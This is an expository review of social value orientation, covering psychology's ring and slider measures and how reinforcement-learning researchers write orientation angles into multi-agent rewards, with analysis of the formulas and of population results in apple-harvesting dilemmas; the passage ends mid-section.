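# Social Value Orientation in Trained Agents and Whether It Shows in Their Internal States

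## Social value orientation, mixed-motive games and the parts of a trained agent

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists have measured it in humans for about half a century, usually by asking people to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the idea. They build an orientation into the reward used to train an agent, place several such agents in a game where their interests partly conflict, and study what the agents learn to do.

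If two agents come out of this training and treat the others in their game differently, the difference may or may not show in their internal states. Perhaps the considerate agent represents how the others are faring and the selfish one doesn't. Perhaps both represent it but act on it differently. Or perhaps neither does, and the considerate agent has only learned habits that happen to suit everyone. Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network, so in principle they can tell these cases apart.

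### From types of people to an angle

The psychological work starts from the decomposed game, in which one person chooses between divisions of money and the other person has no say. In an ordinary game, a player's move depends on both what she wants and what she expects the other player to do, and an observer can't easily separate the two. The decomposed game is designed so that the person choosing doesn't have to predict anyone else's move.

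Each division can be drawn as a point, with her own amount on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical axis. Griesinger and Livingston (1973) used this to build a geometric model of preference. If she values a division at $ax + by$, where $x$ is her amount and $y$ the stranger's, then the arrow $(a, b)$ points in the direction she would most like to move. Her SVO is the arrow's angle from the horizontal axis, $\theta$, which satisfies $\tan\theta = b/a$. Psychologists had previously used a short list of types, and the model gave each type an angle. An individualist maximises her own outcome (0°), a cooperator maximises the sum of the two outcomes (45°), an altruist maximises only the other's outcome (90°), and a competitor maximises her lead over the other (−45°).

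Wim Liebrand turned the geometry into a test in 1984, and he and Charles McClintock published a computerised version in 1988. Participants in this ring measure choose between neighbouring points on a circle around the origin, where neither person gets anything. The instrument summary *Ring Measure of Social Values* lists 24 such choices. In its sample choice, the participant can take $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90, or take $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00. Only someone well into the competitive range takes the $13.00, because she gives up $1.50 only to increase her lead from $18.40 to $20.00.

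To score the test, the experimenter adds up all the chosen amounts, separately for self and other, and finds the angle of the total. Each point on the circle appears in two choices. Someone with a consistent direction picks the point nearest that direction both times, never picks the point opposite it, and picks every other point once. Points spaced evenly around a circle sum to zero, so the extra pick of the nearest point and the missing pick of its opposite leave an arrow towards the nearest point, twice as long as the circle's radius. Inconsistent choices shorten the arrow, so the experimenter can use its length to check consistency.

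Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, used a 32-choice version to sort 133 Dutch students before they played group games for money. The experimenters put the dividing line at 22.5°, halfway between individualist and cooperator. They classified 58 students as cooperators and 68 as defectors, and could not classify the other seven. The defectors made more selfish choices in the games.

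### The slider measure

The ring measure is noisy, and Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed the slider measure to improve on it. They took four points that stand for the four classic types: 50 for self and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 each (prosocial, their name for the cooperator), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). Six lines connect these points in every combination. A participant marks the division she likes best on each line, and the score is

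$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

where $\bar{A}_s$ is the average amount she gave herself and $\bar{A}_o$ the average she gave the other. Subtracting 50 moves the base of the angle to the centre of the circle on which the four points (very nearly) lie. Take someone whose choices average about 85 for herself and 75 for the other. The differences are 35 and 25, and arctan(25/35) is about 35.5°.

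That makes her prosocial. The cut-offs between categories are −12.04°, 22.45° and 57.15°. Murphy and colleagues calculated what a perfectly consistent member of each type would score, then placed each cut-off halfway between neighbouring scores.

| Type | Angle in the geometric model | Slider score of a consistent chooser | Slider category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 61.39° | above 57.15° |
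| Prosocial | 45° | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | 0° | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | −45° | −16.26° | below −12.04° |

The ranges arise because some people are indifferent to where they mark some lines. For example, an individualist doesn't care where she marks the line on which she always gets 85. The slider also compresses the scale. A perfect altruist scores 61° rather than 90° because all six lines sit in one part of the circle. A slider score is therefore not interchangeable with an angle in the geometric model, especially at the extremes.

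The slider gives consistent results when people repeat it. Murphy and colleagues retested people after a week or two, and the two slider angles correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for the ring measure. The slider put 89% of people in the same category both times, compared with 68% for the ring measure, though the samples were small, at 46 and 44 people. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study of 88 students with a longer interval between tests, also found the slider the most reliable of the three main measures, but found that it spreads random answers unevenly over the categories. The positions of the category boundaries may explain this. Someone who marked the exact middle of all six sliders would average 80 for herself and 62.5 for the other person, and would score 22.6°, just on the prosocial side of the boundary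 with the individualists. A score in the low twenties can therefore mean a mild concern for others or no preference at all. Murphy and colleagues have a partial safeguard, because random answers will probably imply circular preferences, which an experimenter can check for.

The angle only weakly predicted cooperation when Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take the slider test and then play a single anonymous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma (described below). The correlation was 0.239, in line with earlier research, so orientation accounted for around 6% of the variation in what people did.

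A single number also doesn't fully describe a person's motive. Some prosocial people want the largest total payoff and others want equal payoffs. The six lines barely distinguish these two motives, but nine further lines in the slider measure do. Among 79 consistently prosocial participants, the two motives were about equally common. Two people with the same angle may therefore be attending to different quantities, either the sum of the payoffs or the difference between them, and the same could be true of trained agents.

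### Given and effective payoffs

So far, no one's outcome has depended on anyone else's choice. When it does, the situation is a game. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how the players' interests align. Their interests are opposed in games like chess and coincide in games like Hanabi, where everyone wins or loses together. Every game in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

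The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. The two payoff columns below give one common set of payoffs. The last two columns show what each outcome is worth to a player who adds the co-player's payoff to her own and to a player who subtracts it.

| What happens | Own payoff | Co-player's payoff | Own plus other (45°) | Own minus other (−45°) |
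|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, co-player defects | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Player defects, co-player cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A player who looks only at her own payoff should defect whatever the other does, since defecting earns her 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Situations like this are common, and many involve far more than two people. *The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) gives the example of drivers who each choose whether to buy an anti-pollution device. A driver who doesn't buy one keeps all the money saved, but everyone shares the dirty air.

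Yet people cooperate in such games more often than one would predict from the payoffs alone. Interdependence theory, a school of social psychology, explains this by distinguishing two payoff tables. The given matrix holds the payoffs set by the rules. Each player transforms it according to her own preferences and acts on the result, the effective matrix. For the 45° player above, cooperation has the higher effective payoff whether the co-player cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2). For the competitor, defection is even more attractive in the effective matrix than in the given one.

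A player whose orientation lies between selfishness and equal weighting may no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $w = \tan\theta$ be the weight she puts on the co-player's payoff relative to her own. If the co-player cooperates, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when $w$ exceeds 2/3, an angle of about 34°. If the co-player defects, cooperating is worth $5w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$, so cooperating is better when $w$ exceeds 1/4, or about 14°. A player at 25° should therefore do the opposite of whatever she expects the co-player to do. Liebrand and colleagues call a game with this pattern a Chicken Dilemma, in which defecting is better only if enough of the others cooperate. A change of orientation can thus turn one game into another, and cooperation need not rise smoothly with the angle.

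Research on trained agents uses the same step. The game supplies the given payoffs, and the designer trains the agent on a reward that also depends on how the co-players did. Designers have more than one formula for this reward.

### Dilemmas that run over time

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) lists two features of real dilemmas that a table of four outcomes leaves out: they stretch over time, and people in them have only partial information about the state of the world and what others are doing. A sequential social dilemma, which is a mixed-motive game played over many steps in a simulated world, includes both. In one that McKee and colleagues use, five players gather apples from scattered patches for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the area around itself. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby, and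 a patch that has been stripped bare never recovers. A player cooperates by repeatedly leaving the last apple in a patch, rather than by choosing an action labelled "cooperate", and benefits only if the others do the same.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) use the term more loosely in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, applying it to the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In the human experiment they draw on, players with a higher SVO cooperated more, so the link between SVO angle and behaviour still holds in a game with several moves.

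### What is inside the agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a small image of its surroundings, and picks an action. A program then computes a number, the training reward, and adjusts the agent's network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less. Write $U_t$ for the training reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor slightly below 1, and training pushes up the expected value of

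$$U_0 + \gamma U_1 + \gamma^2 U_2 + \dots$$

For an ordinary agent, $U_t$ is just the payoff from the game, while for an agent with an SVO it corresponds to the effective matrix.

The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, by assigning a probability to each available action in the current situation. Many agents also have a critic, which predicts the discounted training reward still to come. During training, the program makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if it leads to less. The program also corrects the critic's predictions. In the agents of McKee and colleagues, the policy and critic are two thin output layers on top of one shared network, so both work from the same internal numbers.

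Those numbers are the hidden state. They include the contents of a recurrent layer, which acts as the agent's memory by combining each new observation with the layer's previous contents. If a co-player ate three apples and then moved out of view, the agent can remember this only through that layer. Training determines what each number in the hidden state represents, so the result is a long list of values that no designer has labelled.

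Researchers use probes to test what information such a list contains. For example, an experimenter might want to know whether it encodes how much reward the co-players have collected over the last fifty steps. She knows the true amount from the game's records, even if the agent never received it. She freezes the trained network, lets it play, and stores the hidden state $h$ at each step next to the true amount. She then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, to predict the amount from the hidden state, and tests it on held-out games. If the predictions on those games are accurate, the information is present in a form that is easy to read.

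A probe for the co-players' reward could succeed even on a selfish agent. When co-players eat apples, fewer apples remain in view, and any agent that seeks apples has reason to register that. A successful probe also does not show that the policy uses the information. To find that out, an experimenter has to alter the hidden state and see whether the agent acts differently.

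## How an orientation is written into an agent's reward

To give an agent an orientation of 45°, a designer has to turn the angle into a formula for the training reward. At each step, the formula combines the rewards that the agent and its co-players have just received from the game into a single number, which the agent is trained to increase. Researchers have used several formulas, so two agents with the same stated angle can end up with quite different preferences.

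Below, $r$ is the agent's own reward from the game, $\bar r$ is the average reward of its co-players, and $\theta$ is the assigned orientation.

### A target angle and a penalty for missing it

McKee and colleagues start from the reward angle, which describes how an outcome divides reward between the agent and the others:

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r}{r}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the list of all the players' rewards. If an agent has earned 4 and its co-players have earned 3 on average, the reward angle is about 36.9°. This describes only the outcome, and the agent may have preferred a different one. The orientation enters as a target. In the penalty form, the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target:

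$$U = r - w\,|\theta_{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)|$$

The weight $w$ sets how much of its own reward the agent should give up to get closer to the target. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 90° agents with various weights and kept the weight that produced the most total reward. That was 0.2 in their apple-gathering game and 0.1 in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. They then used the same weights for agents with other orientations.

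Apples rarely reach two players at the same step, which is a problem for any formula that compares rewards. Suppose two agents each eat an apple every other step, in turn. That is an even split, but a reward angle computed step by step would jump between 0° and 90°. McKee and colleagues use a remedy from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, which replaces each player's latest reward with a running total that fades:

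$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + r_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is another number the designer picks. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, the angle for the two alternating agents would move only between about 42° and 48°.

### A weighted sum

Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a simpler formula, the projection form:

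$$U = r\cos\theta + \bar r\sin\theta$$

If the outcome is a point $(r, \bar r)$ and the orientation is an arrow at angle $\theta$, $U$ is how far the point lies along the arrow. This is Griesinger and Livingston's model of human preference with the arrow's length set to 1, and it has no $w$ to choose.

McKee, Bai and Fiske trained agents in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours pick up coloured coins. They weighted each agent's own reward by $\cos\theta$ and its co-player's by $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the agent's orientation. Any coin gives the collector a reward of 1, but taking a coin of the co-player's colour reduces the co-player's reward by 2. Such a coin is therefore worth $\cos\theta - 2\sin\theta$ to the collector, which is negative when $\theta$ is above about 26.6°. Their agents had orientations of 0° and 45°, one below that threshold and one above it.

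*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula without the smoothing. The projection form doesn't need smoothing because it is a weighted sum. The agent's discounted total is $\cos\theta$ times its own discounted reward plus $\sin\theta$ times the others' average, whether or not the apples arrived at the same step.

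Because $\bar r$ is an average over co-players, a 45° agent maximises the group's total reward only in a two-player game. In a five-player game, a 45° agent weighs its own reward equally with the average reward of its four co-players, so each co-player counts a quarter as much as the agent itself. To maximise the total, the agent has to weigh that average four times as heavily as its own reward, which takes an angle of arctan 4, or about 76°.

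*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) begins with the general linear form, $\alpha r + \beta \bar r$, which has two free weights. If $\alpha$ is positive, the weights can be written as an angle, $\arctan(\beta/\alpha)$, and a length, $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$. The length scales the reward the agent learns from without changing how outcomes are ranked. Wei and colleagues set $\beta = 1-\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which rules out competitive agents. The projection form sets the length to 1, but the scale still varies with the angle. If everyone receives 3, for example, the agent's reward is 3 at 0° and 4.24 at 45°. So if two agents at different angles learn at different speeds, the size of the reward may be part of the reason. Madhushani and colleagues train with PopArt, a rescaling method, because reward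 scales differ across their games, and it probably reduces this effect too.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma under both forms

For angles below 90°, dividing the projection form by $\cos\theta$ gives $r + \bar r\tan\theta$, so the thresholds from the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0) carry over. Above 14.0°, cooperation is the better reply to a defector, and above 33.7° it is also the better reply to a cooperator. Between these angles, the agent should do the opposite of its co-player. At 25°, for example, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4.53, mutual cooperation 3.99, cooperating with a defector 2.11 and mutual defection 1.33. The four outcomes rank in the same order in Chicken, another game on which Madhushani and colleagues train agents, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0. Two 25° agents therefore have to settle which of them gives way, and one may end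 up exploiting the other although their orientations are identical.

More concern for others can also leave an agent with no best action. In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, Calderone and Oishi (2024) apply the cosine and sine weights to players' quadratic costs in two-player games, such as two vehicles planning paths around each other. They find that equilibria diverge to infinity at some combinations of angles, and that some games have a cutoff angle above which a player has no best action. For example, suppose moving aside by a distance $x$ costs the mover $x^2$ and saves the co-player $x^2$. The mover's weighted cost is $x^2(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$. Above 45°, this cost falls without limit as $x$ grows, so no distance is best.

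The penalty form needs a reward angle for each outcome. The angle is 45° when both players make the same choice, 0° when the agent defects on a cooperator, and 90° when it cooperates with a defector. (The 90° is a limit, since the ratio there is 5/0.) The table shows what each outcome is worth to a 45° agent under the projection form, and under the penalty form with $w = 0.2$, computed once with angles in degrees and once in radians.

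| What happens | Own and co-player's payoff | Projection form | Penalty form, degrees | Penalty form, radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | 0, 5 | 3.54 | −9 | −0.16 |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 5, 0 | 3.54 | −4 | 4.84 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

These are three different games. The projection agent should always cooperate. The penalty agent should match its co-player if the program works in degrees, and should always defect if it works in radians.

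The thresholds also move. With a target of up to 45°, the penalty agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator when $3 - w(45° - \theta) > 5 - w\theta$, or $w(2\theta - 45°) > 2$. It does better to cooperate with a defector only if its target is above 45° and $w(2\theta - 135°) > 1$. With angles in degrees, these thresholds are 27.5° and 70° for a weight of 0.2, and 32.5° and 72.5° for a weight of 0.1. For targets between the two thresholds, cooperation is the better choice only if the co-player also cooperates. This is roughly the pattern of a Stag Hunt, and the reverse of the Chicken pattern that the projection form produces. With angles in radians, neither weight is large enough to make cooperation the better choice at any target. A 45° agent would need $w$ above about 2.55 to do better by cooperating with a cooperator.

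McKee and colleagues don't say whether the angle in their definition is in degrees or radians. Radians seem more likely, because the usual arctangent function returns radians and the paper gives the spread of orientations within its populations as simple fractions of $\pi$. The size of the penalty also suggests radians. The highest-earning populations in the apple-gathering game collected about 0.3 apples per agent per step. An agent 45° from its target angle would lose 0.16 per step if the angle were in radians, but 9 if it were in degrees, which would far outweigh the rest of its reward. A weight that seems small in a single round can still matter in a long game, because taking one apple greedily shifts the smoothed angle for many steps and the agent is penalized at each of them.

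### Where the two forms part

McKee, Bai and Fiske present the projection form as a new implementation of the same idea, but the two formulas rank outcomes differently. The difference is easiest to see at 0°, where the projection form reduces to $U = r$ and the agent is indifferent to its co-players' rewards. Under the penalty form, with any $w$ above zero, a 0° agent that earns 3 incurs no penalty if its co-players earn nothing, and a penalty for 45° if they also earn 3. For a given reward of its own, its utility therefore rises as their rewards fall toward zero. This matters when such an agent is used as a selfish control, because it has a reason to track its co-players' rewards that a purely selfish agent lacks.

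At 90°, the projection form drops the agent's own reward, while the penalty form keeps it at full value, so even the "altruist" gets 1 for each apple it eats. The penalty is also zero whenever the agent earns nothing and its co-players earn anything, whether one apple or a hundred.

The reward angle does not depend on how large the rewards are, as McKee and colleagues note. Suppose a 45° agent earns 10 and can choose whether its co-players average 10 or 20. The projection form values these outcomes at 14.1 and 21.2, so the agent should prefer that the others get 20. Under the penalty form, the agent should prefer that they get 10, because that outcome is exactly on target, while the outcome with 20 has a reward angle of 63.4°, which is 18.4° off. At 45°, the projection form therefore rewards a large total, while the penalty form rewards equality. Murphy and colleagues found these two motives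 about equally often among prosocial people.

The angle in the projection form does not work as a target either, although Madhushani and colleagues still call it one. If a projection agent at 30° divides 10 apples with one co-player, every apple it keeps is worth $\cos 30° = 0.87$ and every apple it gives away is worth $\sin 30° = 0.5$, so it should keep all ten. Its reward angle would then be 0°, and an observer who saw only the division would judge it completely selfish. A penalty agent with the same target and a large enough $w$ should keep about 6.3 apples and give away 3.7, for a reward angle of 30°.

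### Losses and zeros

The plain arctangent doesn't distinguish a shared gain from a shared loss. Rewards of (3, 3) and (−3, −3) both have a ratio of 1, so both give a reward angle of 45°.

Players can lose reward in the games of McKee and colleagues, where any player can fire a beam that subtracts 50 from the reward of the player it hits and 1 from the reward of the player who fires it. If five players have earned nothing and one hits another, the attacker's reward is −1 and its four co-players' rewards average −12.5. The ratio is 12.5, so the formula gives the attacker an angle of 85.4°, almost that of a perfect altruist. Before any player has gained or lost any reward, the ratio is 0/0 and the angle is undefined.

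Most programming languages have a two-argument arctangent, which takes $\bar r$ and $r$ separately and keeps their signs. It would give −94.6° for the attack. McKee and colleagues may have used it, or some other fix, in their program. Their published definition uses the plain arctangent and has no rule for zeros or losses, and their limit of 0° to 90° applies to the target, not to the angles that agents observe. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the angle by its tangent, which leaves the same ambiguity because opposite directions have the same tangent. How much this affected training is hard to know. McKee and colleagues report that selfish agents fired so often at the beginning that their total rewards were negative, though they quickly learned to stop. The projection form avoids the problem, since it makes the attack worth −12.5 to a 90° agent.

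### Rewards for equality

Before anyone wrote the angle into a reward, Hughes and colleagues trained agents on inequity aversion, which they adapted from an economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With $N$ players, agent $i$ gets

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the agent dislikes being behind and $\beta$ how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt. In games that last many steps, they put the smoothed rewards into the comparisons. They also let every agent observe everyone's smoothed reward at each step, so their networks receive this information directly and don't have to infer it.

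With two players, the formula gives each agent an orientation that depends on whether it is ahead. An agent that is ahead gets $(1-\beta)r + \beta \bar r$, a mildly prosocial weighting, and an agent that is behind gets $(1+\alpha)r - \alpha\bar r$, a competitive one. Hughes and colleagues report their strongest results for $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which correspond to angles of about −40° when behind and 3° when ahead.

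In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion makes cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile only if $\beta$, the weight on dislike of being ahead, is above 0.4, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 would not change the agent's choice. It never makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, because that leaves the agent behind. In longer games, Hughes and colleagues argue, inequity aversion helps because the harm from overharvesting comes long after the greedy act, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. Dislike of being ahead lowers the agent's reward almost at once, which gives it an early signal against overharvesting. Dislike of being behind helps indirectly, by giving agents a reason to fire the beam at co-players who take too much.

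Wei and colleagues combine a weight for others with a taste for equality:

$$U = \left(\alpha r^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\bar r^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1, the formula is the weighted sum again, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller of the two rewards counts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a split of 1 and 9 and a split of 5 and 5 are both worth 5 at $\rho = 1$, but as $\rho$ approaches minus infinity their values approach 1 and 5. Wei and colleagues describe an agent with $\rho = 0$ as indifferent to inequality, which appears to be a mistake. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and the two splits are worth 3 and 5, so the agent still prefers the equal one. Fractional powers don't work for negative rewards, so Wei and colleagues apply the formula to gains and losses separately and subtract. To deal with timing, they use the discounted sum of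 each player's future rewards instead of a fading total of past ones.

### Judging others by one's own reward

Every formula so far needs the co-players' rewards as an input. In a simulation, the program can look them up. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that an agent outside a simulation has no such access. They argue that people don't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that there is no reason for cars from different manufacturers to report their objectives to one another.

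In this method, each agent estimates its co-players' rewards from its own experience. It trains a small model to predict its own reward from an observation, an action and the observation that follows. It then feeds a co-player's observations and action into the same model, which outputs an estimate of the reward the agent would have received in the co-player's place. These estimates go into the fading totals and then into a standard social term, which can be an SVO weighting, inequity aversion or a purely benevolent term proportional to the others' average reward.

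In Escape Room, one of the three games, five agents each choose between a lever, a door and staying put. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point of reward, and if at least three agents pull it at the same step, each agent at the door gains 10. Selfish agents never learn to pull, because pulling only helps somebody else. A self-referenced agent that has been through the open door has learned the reward for doing so, and can recognise the benefit when a co-player gets there. Agents with the benevolent term or with inequity aversion reached the group's best possible score of 17 per episode, as did agents with access to the true rewards.

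The method requires every agent to receive all the others' observations and actions during training. Its estimates of the other agents' rewards match the true rewards only if everyone values the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of five agents in Clean Up (their version of Cleanup), self-referenced agents still cooperated, but they could not detect that those two valued apples more. In Commons Harvest, a seven-player apple-gathering game where the reward models were least accurate, agents given the true rewards produced more than self-referenced agents.

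An angle in this paper also means something different from the same angle in the projection form. The SVO term is added to the agent's ordinary reward, so the agent's own outcome counts twice. If the social term has weight $\alpha$ and we ignore the smoothing, the effective angle is $\arctan\left(\alpha\sin\theta/(1+\alpha\cos\theta)\right)$. When $\alpha$ is 1, a nominal 45° is effectively 22.5°.

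### In the reward or in the advantage

Mohamed and colleagues also distinguish between adding a social term to the reward and adding it to the advantage, which is the difference between the rewards that followed an action and the critic's prediction of them.

A designer can add the social term to the reward. The critic then learns to predict the sum of the agent's own reward and the social term. Suppose that in some situation the agent can expect 2 more apples, its co-players can expect 6 on average, and the social term is the co-players' average. A well-trained critic will predict 8. In the papers discussed here, all the earlier formulas in this section work this way. McKee, Bai and Fiske, for example, recompute the reward before the critic uses it.

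Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and add the social term to the advantage. The critic still learns to predict 2, and the social term affects only which actions become more probable. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) describes a middle option with two value functions, where one predicts the game's reward, the other predicts the social reward, and the policy learns from the total. In the example, they would predict 2 and 6.

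A term in the advantage has to depend on what the agent does. If the program adds the same amount whichever action the agent takes, it pushes every action's probability up equally, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, the pushes cancel on average. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a score for how much better things went for each co-player than expected. For co-player $j$ at a single step, the score is

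$$\hat r_j - V(o_j) + \gamma V(o_j')$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the estimated reward, $o_j$ and $o_j'$ are the co-player's observations before and after the step, and $V$ is the agent's own critic. The program accumulates these scores over later steps, so that an action can get credit for benefits that arrive after a delay. If an agent strips a patch of its last apples, its critic rates the co-players' positions as worse, their scores fall, and the greedy action loses credit. The authors concede that an agent trained in this way isn't maximising any fixed objective. Its orientation is a rule for weighting updates, and no reward function $U$ corresponds to it.

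Whether a preference works better in the reward or in the advantage depends on the preference. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward, where being ahead lowers the agent's reward and the agent can learn to avoid it. In the advantage, it only shifts weight between the agents' scores, and agents trained that way never got out of Escape Room. The benevolent term worked better in the advantage in Escape Room and Commons Harvest, and about equally well in either place in Clean Up. The choice also affected who did the work. In Clean Up, agents with the benevolent term and the true rewards produced the most, at 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion in the reward produced about 12% less, and each took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

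That last result depended on a look-ahead that adds the agent's own critic's estimate of each co-player's future reward. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off even though apples will soon grow for it. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, the look-ahead compared predictions made from different parts of the map, and cooperation under inequity aversion collapsed. Agents with the benevolent term in the advantage kept cooperating.

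## What populations with assigned orientations learn to do

A reward formula determines what training pushes each agent towards, but not what the whole group will do, because the agents all learn at the same time. Agents with higher angles mostly behave more considerately, though agents with the same angle sometimes end up behaving in opposite ways.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues used the penalty form in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, their game of scattered apple patches. They trained agents in populations of 30 and drew five to play together in each episode, so an agent kept meeting new combinations of co-players.

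For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations: four with every agent at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each population's 30 angles from a normal distribution. They used five means (15° to 75°) and four standard deviations (5.6° to 11.3°), and trained four populations for each of the 20 combinations.

In the table, the return is the population's total reward at the end of training, with standard deviations in brackets. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if a single agent earns everything.

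| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
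| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the all-altruist populations earned the most. In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists, and every population averaging 45° or less earned almost nothing. The uniform 45° populations were the most equal in HarvestPatch but earned hardly more than the selfish ones. At 45° the penalty form rewards equal shares, and five agents that strip the patches together at the same pace get equal shares.

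Because a group's total return can hide a lot of inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (p < 0.001), and in Cleanup it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (p = 0.020).

The paper doesn't specify whether the collective return adds up the rewards of five players or all 30 agents, but these medians are only consistent with 30. If 587.6 were the total for five selfish players with nearly equal rewards, their median would be well over 100. The altruists in HarvestPatch therefore gathered about 0.05 apples per agent per step, not the 0.3 that comes from dividing by five. If the program works in radians, the penalty for a 45° miss is 0.16 per step, which is larger than the harvest. In that case, training pushed these agents mainly towards their target angles and only secondarily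 towards apples.

### The mixture or the mean

McKee and colleagues attribute the better medians to diversity, but their design can't fully establish this. They trained no uniform population at 60° or 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in both spread and average angle. The two kinds share only one average, 45°, where mixing raised the return from 665.9 to 764.1 in HarvestPatch and from 1.1 to 6.3 in Cleanup. Neither gain is large compared with the variation between populations. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction), but the corresponding interaction in Cleanup was not significant (p = 0.30).

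There is some later evidence that the average matters more. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built a suite of nine fast-running social dilemma games and trained uniform groups on them. In one method, every agent counts each co-player's reward as a fixed fraction of its own. For the seven players of Clean Up, their version of Cleanup, these fractions convert into angles of the projection form:

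| Weight on each co-player's reward | Equivalent angle | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 56° | 1260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 72° | 1780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 77° | 1310 ± 410 |
| 1 (everyone shares equally) | 81° | 970 ± 90 |

So a group of identical agents can also do better in this game by sharing less than fully. Guo and colleagues suggest that when agents share all their rewards, each has trouble learning which of its own actions produced a reward. This difficulty, rather than diversity, could explain much of the gap between 563.8 and 1938.5. But the formula, learning algorithm and number of players differ from those in the original set-up, so only testing a uniform population at 75° in that set-up would settle the question.

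### Identical altruists in opposite roles

The HarvestPatch altruists have an oddly low equality score of 0.29 in the first table. A population of 30 agents would score about the same if nine of them split all the reward equally and the other 21 got nothing.

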